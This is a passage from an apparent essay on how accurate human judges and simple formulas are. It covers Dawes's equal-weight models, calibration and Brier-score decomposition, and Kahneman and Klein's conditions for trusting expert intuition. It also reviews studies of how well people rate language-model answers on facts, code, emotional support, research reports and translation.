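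| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The average set of random weights beat the judges on four tasks and tied with them on the fifth. Dawes had reported this result earlier in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. Random weights also did about as well as the copies. This changes how to interpret Goldberg's result, because a copy may beat the judge without capturing any knowledge of which cues matter most. On these tasks, the judges' useful knowledge seems to have been mainly about which way each cue pointed.

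Equal weights beat the copies every time. Simply adding the cues reached 0.97 even on the ellipses, an artificial task in which experimenters had set each shape's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs. Individually, only five of the 29 psychologists and none of the 80 Illinois judges beat equal weights. The figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is less reliable than those in the other rows. It rests on only 23 students because the committee had changed its rating scale.

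The reason weights matter so little is easiest to see with two cues. Suppose they are unrelated to each other, we measure both on the same scale, and their correlations with the quality of an answer are $r_1 = 0.4$ and $r_2 = 0.2$. If we give them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correlation of the total with quality is

$$\frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

The best weights are 2 and 1, which give 0.45. Equal weights give 0.42, and reversing the best weights to 1 and 2 still gives 0.36. Dawes, borrowing a term from two other researchers, calls this a "flat maximum" because accuracy hardly changes near the best weights. But if we use equal weights and subtract the weaker cue when we should add it, the result drops to 0.14.

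The choice of weights matters even less when the cues tend to go together. Suppose one person counts the first cue double and another counts the second double. If the cues are uncorrelated, the two people's totals have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to 0.93, so the two people would rank most answers in much the same order. If the cues have a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.50. Thoroughness and brevity are likely to conflict in this way, so someone scoring answers on both would need to think about how to trade one for the other.

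Tuned weights are unreliable when the sample is small, although in theory they should do best. Dawes's rule of thumb is that tuning needs at least 15 to 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights on new cases. Tuned weights did worse than equal weights on the Illinois data (90 students, ten cues) but easily beat them on the psychiatric data (861 patients, 11 cues).

Choosing the right cues may matter more than tuning their weights. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". For the same psychiatric patients, Goldberg tried a formula from his earlier work on this diagnosis, which adds three of the 11 scores, subtracts two others and ignores the rest. It reached 0.44, nearly matching the best possible weighting of all 11 scores.

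### Random weights against hiring experts

Many of the judges in Dawes's table were students. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) repeated the test with professionals. A consulting firm supplied its records on 847 candidates for management jobs, in one dataset from a financial company and two from a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, tests and group exercises. They had scored each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, then combined the scores in their heads into an overall rating. The outcome to be predicted was supervisors' ratings of job performance.

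Yu and Kuncel drew seven random positive weights, applied them to every candidate in a dataset, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also tried an inconsistent version, with new random weights for every candidate.

| Correlation with job performance | Financial company (231 people) | Food retailer, 1980s (195 people) | Food retailer, 1990s (421 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
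| Random weights, same for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Random weights, new for each person (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights, fitted to the same people | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At the food retailer, all 10,000 sets of fixed random weights predicted performance better than the psychologists did in both datasets. At the financial company, 77% of the sets did, though the average margin was tiny. The psychologists at the food retailer did only about as well as a procedure that picked new random weights for each candidate.

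That doesn't prove that each psychologist was so inconsistent. Each dataset had between 23 and 30 psychologists, who on average assessed only about nine candidates each in the two smaller datasets and 14 in the largest. That was too few to measure any one psychologist's accuracy, so Yu and Kuncel analysed all the ratings together. If one psychologist valued leadership most and another valued judgement, or if one was more generous, the combined ratings would look inconsistent even if each psychologist followed a steady rule. A formula that treats all candidates alike avoids this problem as well. Developers who split thousands of answers among many raters get the same mix of inconsistency within raters and differences between them.

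### What a simple formula needs

A formula can't be more accurate than its cues allow. If $R_e$ is 0.1, even perfect weights applied with perfect consistency give an accuracy of only 0.1. A rubric that awards points for a proof's layout and notation can't be used to tell whether the proof is valid, however carefully someone applies it.

A higher value on each cue must also indicate a better answer, whatever the values of the other cues. Length fails this test because an answer can be too short or too long. A raw count of citations fails too, because citations count in an answer's favour only if the sources exist. Someone who knows the subject can often fix such cues by recoding them, for example by counting only real sources. Dawes thought experts excelled at knowing what to look for and whether it was a good or bad sign.

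A formula sometimes needs little more than whether each factor should raise or lower the prediction. When a doctor in a bar challenged Dawes to predict how well he and his wife got along, Dawes thought of subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they had sex. One partner in each of 42 couples had kept records of both. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while only two of the 30 happy couples did.

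The cues also need comparable scales. Dawes gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw figures gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades barely count. The usual remedy is to measure how far each cue is above or below its average, relative to its normal spread. In a rubric, the maximum points for each item similarly set its scale, but an item on which nearly every answer gets full marks has little effect on the ranking, no matter how many points it carries.

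Badly scaled cues may explain the one published exception to bootstrapping that Dawes knew of. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%, and most officers beat their own copies. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. After he rescaled them and rebuilt the copies, 72% of the copies beat their officers. (A single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right for 80% of the firms.)

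None of these conditions requires a record of right answers, which tuning the weights would need. This may be the most useful feature of equal weights for judging model answers. Dawes describes how Denver used equal weights in the 1970s to settle a dispute over police ammunition. The two sides had been arguing about particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it.

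The ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders in this case turned out to be almost identical, so equal weights in effect counted one concern twice. A rubric with three differently worded items about clarity would have the same problem.

Finally, a formula that imitates a judge keeps the judge's mistaken beliefs. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a copy of them will misuse it too. Suppose that an answer's factual care correlates at 0.6 with its quality, that a confident tone has no correlation with quality, and that care and tone are unrelated. A rater who weights them equally, with a consistency of 0.8 and no extra knowledge, reaches an accuracy of 0.34. A copy of this rater reaches 0.42, and a formula that ignores tone reaches 0.60. The copy removes the rater's noise but consistently gives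 tone the same mistaken weight. The same risk applies to a reward model, which is also a model of its raters.

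## When does an expert's confidence track accuracy?

Raters who are wrong about which cues matter would do less harm if they knew which of their verdicts were doubtful, because they could flag those verdicts and the developer could send them to someone else or give them less weight in training. To follow Grove and Meehl's advice to overrule a formula only for a very clear reason, people also need to be able to tell a clear reason from one that only feels clear. Both the flagging and the advice depend on whether people are more often right when they feel sure.

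### Calibration and telling cases apart

Calibration is the match between how confident someone says they are and how often they turn out to be right. If a rater is "80% sure" that each of 100 answers is correct, and about 80 of them are, the rater is well calibrated at that level. The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If $p_i$ is the stated chance that answer $i$ is correct, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, the score over $N$ answers is

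$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose three raters estimate the probability that each of the same ten answers is correct, and five of the answers are correct. Ann gives all ten 50%. Ben gives 80% to five answers, four of them correct, and 20% to the other five, one of them correct. Cara gives 90% to the five correct answers and 60% to the five wrong ones.

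Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ann's numbers are useless for deciding which answers to trust. Cara is badly overconfident, since she gives an average chance of 75% to answers that are right half the time. Yet she is the only one who put every correct answer above every wrong one. The Brier score mixes these two abilities, and we can separate them by grouping together all the judgements that have the same stated probability:

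$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of judgements in group $k$, $p_k$ is the probability stated for them, $o_k$ is the share that were correct, and $\bar{o}$ is the share correct overall. The first term is the calibration error. The second measures how well the rater separated good answers from bad and is subtracted because separation improves the score. The last term depends only on the answers and is 0.25 for all three raters.

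| | Calibration error | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.185 |

Cara's fault is the easier one to fix. If she keeps judging this way, a developer with a record of her past verdicts can read her 90% as "correct" and her 60% as "wrong", and her score falls to 0. No such rule can help Ann, because she says the same thing about every answer. (In practice the developer would need far more than ten judgements. A rater whose 80% verdicts really are right 80% of the time will get exactly four out of five only 41% of the time.)

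### Forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. The US National Weather Service began issuing a chance of rain to the public nationwide in 1965, which, as *Probability forecasting in meteorology* notes, has given researchers very large sets of forecasts to check. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. But *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the service's rain forecasts, though fairly well calibrated, were somewhat weak at distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

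An earlier experiment suggests that the form of the question matters too. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, worked with four forecasters in Denver with an average of 26 years' experience. Two of them gave a range of temperatures that they were 50% sure would contain the next high or low, and a wider one that they were 75% sure of. The temperatures fell inside these ranges about as often as they should have. The other two had to use ranges 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide and say how likely each was to contain the temperature. Their probabilities were considerably too high. With only two forecasters using each method, the difference may have come from the forecasters rather than the question.

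Physicians are the usual contrasting example. In Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted 2009), nine physicians at an outpatient clinic examined 1,531 patients with a cough and estimated each one's chance of having pneumonia. They greatly overestimated it, and most of the patients they thought very likely to have pneumonia did not have it. But their estimates did reflect how strongly the presence or absence of each symptom predicted the disease. The physicians were more like Cara than Ann, because their estimates were too high but still informative.

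The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians. The Denver forecasters had stated probabilities on the job for four to eight years, and learned the next day whether they were right. A physician may also say "70%" partly out of caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A rater told to watch for dangerous medical advice might overstate the danger for the same reason.

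Most people resemble the physicians more than the forecasters. Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reprints the conclusions of a 1981 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, who found overconfidence in most tasks, and more of it in harder ones. When people gave a range they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Training helped only to a limited extent.

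### Why confidence grows without accuracy

Learning more about a case can raise a judge's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, a real patient's life story in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes and said how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20%. Between the first instalment and the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 28%.

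As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each one and could predict how they would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt the same confidence with every new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people feel sure when the information in front of them fits together, even if it is poor. Several weak facts that repeat each other fit together well, so they produce too much confidence.

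Political experts show the same gap on a larger scale. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Tetlock compared their forecasts with crude rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or that the recent trend would continue, and found no area in which the experts clearly did better. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts were no better at long-term forecasting than untrained newspaper readers.

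Kahneman and Klein blame experts' poor forecasts more on the task than on the experts. They ask how the twentieth century would have differed if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have foreseen the difference. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments support this explanation. Most of their questions had answers within months, and some forecasters did well year after year.

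### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Gary Klein had spent his career studying experts whose intuition works. He found that fire commanders usually recognise the kind of fire they are facing and think of one plan, without comparing options. They imagine carrying it out and change it only if they foresee a problem. Kahneman's career had focused on how intuition fails. The two expected to disagree when they began working together, but they agreed on two conditions under which intuition deserves trust.

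The first condition is a regular environment, where the available cues have a stable relationship with what happens. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, but a share that is about to rise probably doesn't, because traders would already have acted on any public sign. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players can't know the next card, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones.

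The second is a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and the infections he caused seemed to confirm his predictions.

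The psychologist James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992 by sorting professions according to how well their experienced members performed.

| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
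| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Kahneman and Klein think the bottom row describes most professions. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People have trouble seeing where their skill ends, and a professional who gains confidence from good feedback on one task easily carries that confidence over to another. Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Engineers and forecasters tended to refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because they would suffer directly for a mistake.

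The two conditions also help explain why formulas have so often beaten experts. In Kahneman and Klein's reading, the studies that found this mostly involved weak and uncertain cues, which people struggle to detect and then use inconsistently. The studies contain no clear case of clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. Kahneman and Klein also expect formulas to win when the cues are so reliable that a person loses only through lapses of attention. Checking the arithmetic in a model's answer is one such task.

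An expert's intuition can be accurate even when the expert can't explain it. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers went through specific cases with them and found a set of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. So a lawyer's vague sense that something is wrong with a memo could be worth acting on, if the lawyer has seen many such memos and learned how they turned out.

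### Do raters of model answers meet the conditions?

Some parts of rating model answers help raters develop skill. A written answer doesn't change while the rater reads it, which Shanteau considered an advantage, and a rater may see thousands of answers. Some cues in answers to factual questions also have a stable meaning. For example, a citation to a case that doesn't exist is always a bad sign.

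Raters often don't get the feedback they need to learn whether their judgments are right. Someone who rates code can run it and see whether it works. But someone who compares two medical answers usually moves on to the next pair without learning which advice was better, because nobody follows it and reports back. Any feedback raters do get is likely to be about whether they agreed with other raters or a supervisor. This can teach them to predict their colleagues' judgments, including any shared mistakes, and they will feel more skilled as they agree more often.

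Professional experience only partly prepares someone to judge model answers. A doctor has had feedback on treating patients, which is different from feedback on spotting errors in fluent prose about patients nobody has examined. The cues a rater has learned, like those in a formula, can also stop working when a newer model makes different mistakes.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect poor calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people with coherent beliefs should always expect to be well calibrated if they learn the outcome of each event before judging the next. Without that feedback, they should expect it for a set of events they regard as interchangeable only if they also regard the events as independent. Raters' judgements often aren't independent. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that a drug is safe in pregnancy and judges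 ten answers that all depend on it. The rater can reasonably say 70% each time, but will be right about all ten or none of them.

People's confidence in model answers seems to go wrong in the way Oskamp's experiment would suggest. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

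The researchers then rewrote the explanations to express doubt when the model's internal confidence was low. This improved both people's calibration and their ability to tell good answers from bad. But it also means that people's confidence followed the wording, so a model that sounded sure without reason could mislead them. The participants were members of the public judging models that are now old. Hired experts with time to check sources might do better. And if models have become more accurate while people's trust has stayed the same, people would now overestimate them by less.

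### Testing judges before trusting them

Testing each judge on questions with known answers is the obvious remedy if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy and job titles are an uncertain one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to do this for panels of experts, who typically estimate things that nobody can yet measure, such as future sea levels. Each expert answers the real questions and about ten "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers are unknown to the experts but which the analyst knows or soon will.

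Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the scoring. For each quantity, an expert gives five values: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and others for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. These divide the possible answers into six intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them with probabilities of 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5%. Calling these probabilities $p_i$ and the shares that actually fall into each interval $s_i$, the mismatch over $N$ questions is

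$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{6} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Suppose for one expert, three of the ten true values fall below the lowest figure, three fall above the highest, and one falls into each of the four intervals between. The mismatch is 15.1 and the score is about 0.01, so this expert's ranges are almost certainly too narrow. For another expert, the six intervals contain 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 0 true values. The mismatch is 1.6 and the score is about 0.90.

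An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how narrow they are and multiplies the two scores. Calibration affects the product most because it varies far more between experts. He avoids using the Brier score alone because a badly calibrated judge can beat a well-calibrated one. Suppose two forecasters each give a 60% chance of rain on 500 days and 40% on another 500. For the first, it rains on 300 of the 60% days and 200 of the 40% days, which is perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24. For the second, it rains on all of the 60% days and none of the 40% days. That gives a better score, 0.16, although anyone who took these numbers literally would be badly misled. Whether this is a flaw depends on the use, since a developer who can correct the numbers afterwards, as with Cara, is better off with the second forecaster.

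Experts often do poorly on calibration tests. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gathered 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to air traffic control. Only 133 of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual cut-off for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. That cut-off is fairly lenient because, according to Cooke, ten questions can reveal only gross differences. Most panels had at least one or two experts who scored above it, but the best score on a panel was generally at least 10,000 times the worst.

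A high score could be luck, which would be no reason to favour the expert who got it. To test this, Cooke and colleagues dealt each question's answers out at random among the same number of invented experts, and repeated this 1,000 times for every panel. If the real experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. If some experts are consistently better, shuffling will mix their answers with other people's bad ones, and the average score will fall because a few bad misses push a calibration score close to zero. The real average landed in the top 5% of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 panels, whereas luck alone would put it there in two or three. The chance of getting 20 by luck is less than one in ten trillion.

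This is strong evidence that experts' scores reflect something stable about them, at least across questions in the same session. It doesn't show that the same people would score best a year later or on a different subject, and there is reason to doubt they would, because most experts' skill is uneven. Cooke's results are also about estimating quantities, which is quite different from judging a page of text.

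Developers could adapt the idea by mixing answers whose faults they already know into a rater's ordinary work and asking for the chance that each answer contains a serious error. With enough of these test answers, they could tell whether the rater is more like Ann, Ben or Cara. The test answers would have to match the real work closely, because a lawyer who catches every invented citation may still miss a bad argument. Suitable test answers are easy to find for arithmetic and citations. To test how well raters judge the soundness of an argument, developers could add flaws to a strong memo, but raters who notice planted flaws might still miss the ones that models produce.

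## How accurate are people when they judge model answers?

Besides testing raters with planted flaws, researchers have checked their verdicts on ordinary model answers against program tests, trained specialists or slower fact-checking. Only a handful of studies have made such checks, and hardly any of them compare the raters with a simple rule, as the studies in Meehl's tradition did.

### What untrained raters notice

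Hosking and colleagues ran an early check of this kind in 2023, on models that are now very old. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides). One group of crowd workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, unreasonable refusals and false statements. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then looked for the weights on the ten errors that best reproduced the overall scores, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists' judgments.

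Refusals lowered the overall score most. False statements and misrepresentations of something in the user's request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, which is too few to tell whether they affect the score.

A small weight on false statements could mean that raters forgave them or didn't notice them. The same researchers' experiment on tone suggests that people often didn't notice. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

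| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd workers found factual errors in cautious answers about three times as often as in authoritative ones, but the researchers found them half as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Anyone who relied on the crowd workers to choose the more accurate style would therefore probably have chosen the wrong one. The researchers marked only about 60 answers in each style, so their own ranking of the styles is uncertain, but chance can't easily explain a gap as wide as 2% versus 25%.

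The crowd workers also worked quickly. They were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only 60p per pair of answers, which they had to check for every kind of error. Typical pay across the study was more than £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on each pair. The table therefore shows what people catch in a quick check, and they might have caught more with half an hour.

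Raters also gave higher overall scores to answers that sounded assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or used complex language (0.53), although good answers may also sound more assured. They preferred longer answers too, until the text became repetitive. Complex language did not mislead them about facts, though, since they reported errors about equally often in simple and complex answers.

Raters were very good at spotting irrelevant answers. When researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, raters scored it below its partner more than 97% of the time. But the workers checking for errors also marked the swapped answer as false or self-contradictory more often, even though being off-topic doesn't make an answer either. They seem to have let their poor opinion of the answer affect judgments they should have made separately.

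### Developers judging code

Researchers can check judgments of programs more reliably, because they can run the programs. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked 18 software developers to compare pairs of short programs. Three developers judged each pair, each spending nearly eight minutes on average, and the majority verdict counted. In some pairs, one program passed an extensive set of tests and the other failed. In others, one program needed fewer processor instructions, or an automatic security checker found a weakness in only one.

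The researchers gave half a point whenever the developers picked no winner. The last column, based on the researchers' figures, shows how often the developers were right when they did pick one.

| Which program is... | Pairs | Accuracy | No winner picked | Accuracy when they picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 660 | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| faster | 352 | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| more secure | 207 | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

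These developers were good at recognising correct code, and far better than any language model the researchers tried in 2024. They scored low on security because they usually saw no difference between the two programs, though they were mostly right when they did see one. Their score on speed was middling because they nearly always picked a winner and were wrong more than a fifth of the time.

The researchers were surprised that the developers felt more confident about security than about speed, even though they scored lower on security. The mismatch disappears if ties are left out. The developers reported "very high" confidence most often for correctness, then security, then speed, and their accuracy without ties follows the same order. However, nobody reported low confidence about anything, including the many security flaws they missed, because a developer who sees no flaw has no reason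 to feel doubtful.

This test was easier than ordinary rating in one way, because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. The security comparisons may also have been unfair. A language model rewrote each flagged program until the checker no longer flagged it. If the original warning was a false alarm, developers who correctly judged the two programs equally secure lost half a point.

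Evidence on answers in ordinary prose is weaker. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people were given the relevant background and compared pairs of answers to the same question. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they chose the answer that a model grader had scored higher for correctness. But the researchers were using the people to check the grader, so the 16 disagreements could be errors by either.

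### Emotional support

Professional quality is usually judged by someone with more training. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, applied this standard to replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to distressed or worried people on Reddit. For each post, the model wrote one reply with no special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. The researchers checked whether each reply soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the person's own view of what had happened and who was to blame. Across about 9,000 replies, the friend version endorsed the person's view more than the ordinary one did, and the therapist version endorsed it less.

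The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults without clinical training. About three people judged each reply. Two raters from a university's counselling programme marked 60 of the same replies. The table counts only the features on which these two experts agreed.

| | Lay majority found it when both experts did | Lay majority found none when neither expert did |
|---|---|---|
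| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Offering another view | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

The lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the ordinary, friend and therapist versions almost equally helpful, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78. Chi and colleagues conclude that user ratings are a poor way to detect endorsement.

The table supports a milder conclusion. The lay raters' scores average about 73% across the two columns for all three features, and guessing would score 50%. By this measure, they could tell whether a reply contained endorsement about as well as they could tell whether it contained soothing. They marked endorsement less readily, whereas they marked soothing in many replies where the experts saw none. But individual lay raters agreed with each other much less about endorsement than about the other two features, so one person's mark for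 it is very weak evidence.

The experts' judgments are not a firm standard either. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement, and the researchers counted only the cases on which the experts agreed, which were probably the easier ones. Endorsement isn't always a fault, because someone whose friend has betrayed them may need to hear that the friend behaved badly. The nearly equal helpfulness ratings therefore don't prove that anyone judged badly, but a developer who collected only those ratings would not have known that the friend version agreed with people more.

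### Experts in the field and experts on the question

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined a finer difference in expertise. They hired five people with advanced degrees, four of them in computer science, to judge long research reports written by AI systems. An expert needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and twice as long when also checking citations and marking irrelevant passages.

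In one part of the study, the four computer scientists judged reports on 20 existing questions in or near their own areas. In another part, all five experts wrote questions about subjects they knew very well, usually from their own research, and judged reports on those. The experts' preferences agreed with a model grader's scores on 65.0% of pairs for the existing questions and 57.3% for the questions the experts had written. Hwang and colleagues infer that the grader can imitate the judgments of a general researcher in the field but not those of a real specialist.

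I doubt the overall figures can support this. They are 39 of 60 pairs against 43 of 75, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if deeper expertise made no difference. Other things also changed besides the experts' knowledge. The questions were new, a fifth expert had joined, and the researchers had replaced the report-writing system on which experts and the grader had disagreed most.

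In a follow-up, the researchers went back to passages where an expert and the grader had disagreed about relevance, and showed the expert the grader's reasons. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the grader's, or call the difference a matter of opinion. They kept their own answer only about one time in six, both on the existing questions and on questions about their own subjects. They switched more often on the existing questions, and on their own subjects they tended to call the difference a matter of opinion.

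This suggests that someone who knows the field but not the exact question can easily be persuaded to change many of their verdicts. We can't tell whether the experts who switched were correcting mistakes or were swayed by a fluent explanation, because there was no answer key. Even on their own subjects, the experts wanted different things from a report. One tended to prefer reports that were relevant and covered the expected points, while another cared more about whether sources supported the claims. Two experts given the same pair of reports agreed only 55% of the time.

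### Rating the model or its reputation

Users' ratings are a poor guide to a model if they depend on something other than the model, even though users can't be mistaken about what they like. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested for this with 162 people, who each used one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each person first read a web page describing either their model or a stronger or weaker one, then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message about a job and invent funny acronyms.

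Before using their model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had read an understated one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The descriptions had no clear effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's actual capability.

The researchers also looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings of the model's usefulness and intelligence. The quality of the person's work predicted almost nothing (coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, where 1 would be a perfect match). Whether the model had met their expectations predicted much more (0.47 and 0.50), as did how much more capable they felt at working with it (0.47 and 0.36). Morabito and colleagues conclude that people's ratings still reflect how the product was pitched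 to them, even after they have used it.

That conclusion goes too far, because a rating can be accurate without changing. Suppose one person expects an excellent model, gets one, and rates it 6 before and after. Another expects a poor model, gets one, and rates it 3 both times. Both ratings match the models' quality, but neither has changed, so a study of changes would find no link with quality. People in the experiment did adjust their ratings to the real models. They lowered their ratings of oversold models, raised their ratings of undersold ones, and made larger adjustments when the description had been less accurate.

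The measure of quality was also noisy, which makes a real link harder to detect. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Still, the experiment shows that a description can shift ratings of the same model, and that about half an hour of use doesn't fully undo the shift. Hiding the model's name from raters should remove most of this problem, unless they recognise the model by its style.

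### Raters against formulas

In the work on code, the rule is used as the answer key, so it isn't tested against the raters. No published study seems to have scored both human raters and a simple rule on the same chatbot answers with a known truth. That is the most important gap in the evidence on whether Meehl's finding carries over.

The closest evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have long used formulas to save the cost of human raters. Two of the best known, BLEU and chrF, count how many short runs of words or characters a machine's translation shares with one written by a person, without taking into account what either text means.

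In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined translations from a 2020 international competition. For their standard, they had professional translators mark every error, up to five per passage, and added up fixed penalties: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. They compared this standard with the scores from the competition's own raters, who were researchers and translators for German and crowd workers for English. They also had new crowd workers and a separate group of professionals give each passage an overall score from 0 to 6.

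We can use their published scores to count how often each method ranked two machine translation systems in the same order as the standard did. There were 21 pairs of systems for German and 28 for English, and guessing would get half of them right.

| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Competition's raters | 67% | 64% |
| New crowd workers | 90% | 57% |
| Professional translators | 95% | 98% |
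| Five simple formulas, on average | 84% | 67% |

The formulas were much more accurate than the competition's raters on German and slightly more accurate on English. They did worse than the new crowd workers in one comparison and better in the other. The professionals were more accurate than the formulas in both comparisons, but they had some advantages. Three professionals scored each passage, compared with one crowd worker, and other professionals had set the standard for accuracy.

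So untrained raters sometimes judged less accurately than a formula that a short computer program can apply. But the formulas could compare each output with a good translation someone had already written, and raters of chatbot answers usually can't count on having one. The formulas also did badly when the researchers added human translations to the systems being ranked. Automatic methods in general, including newer ones, then got only 56% of the pairs right for German and 58% for English, while the professionals put every human translation above every machine one.

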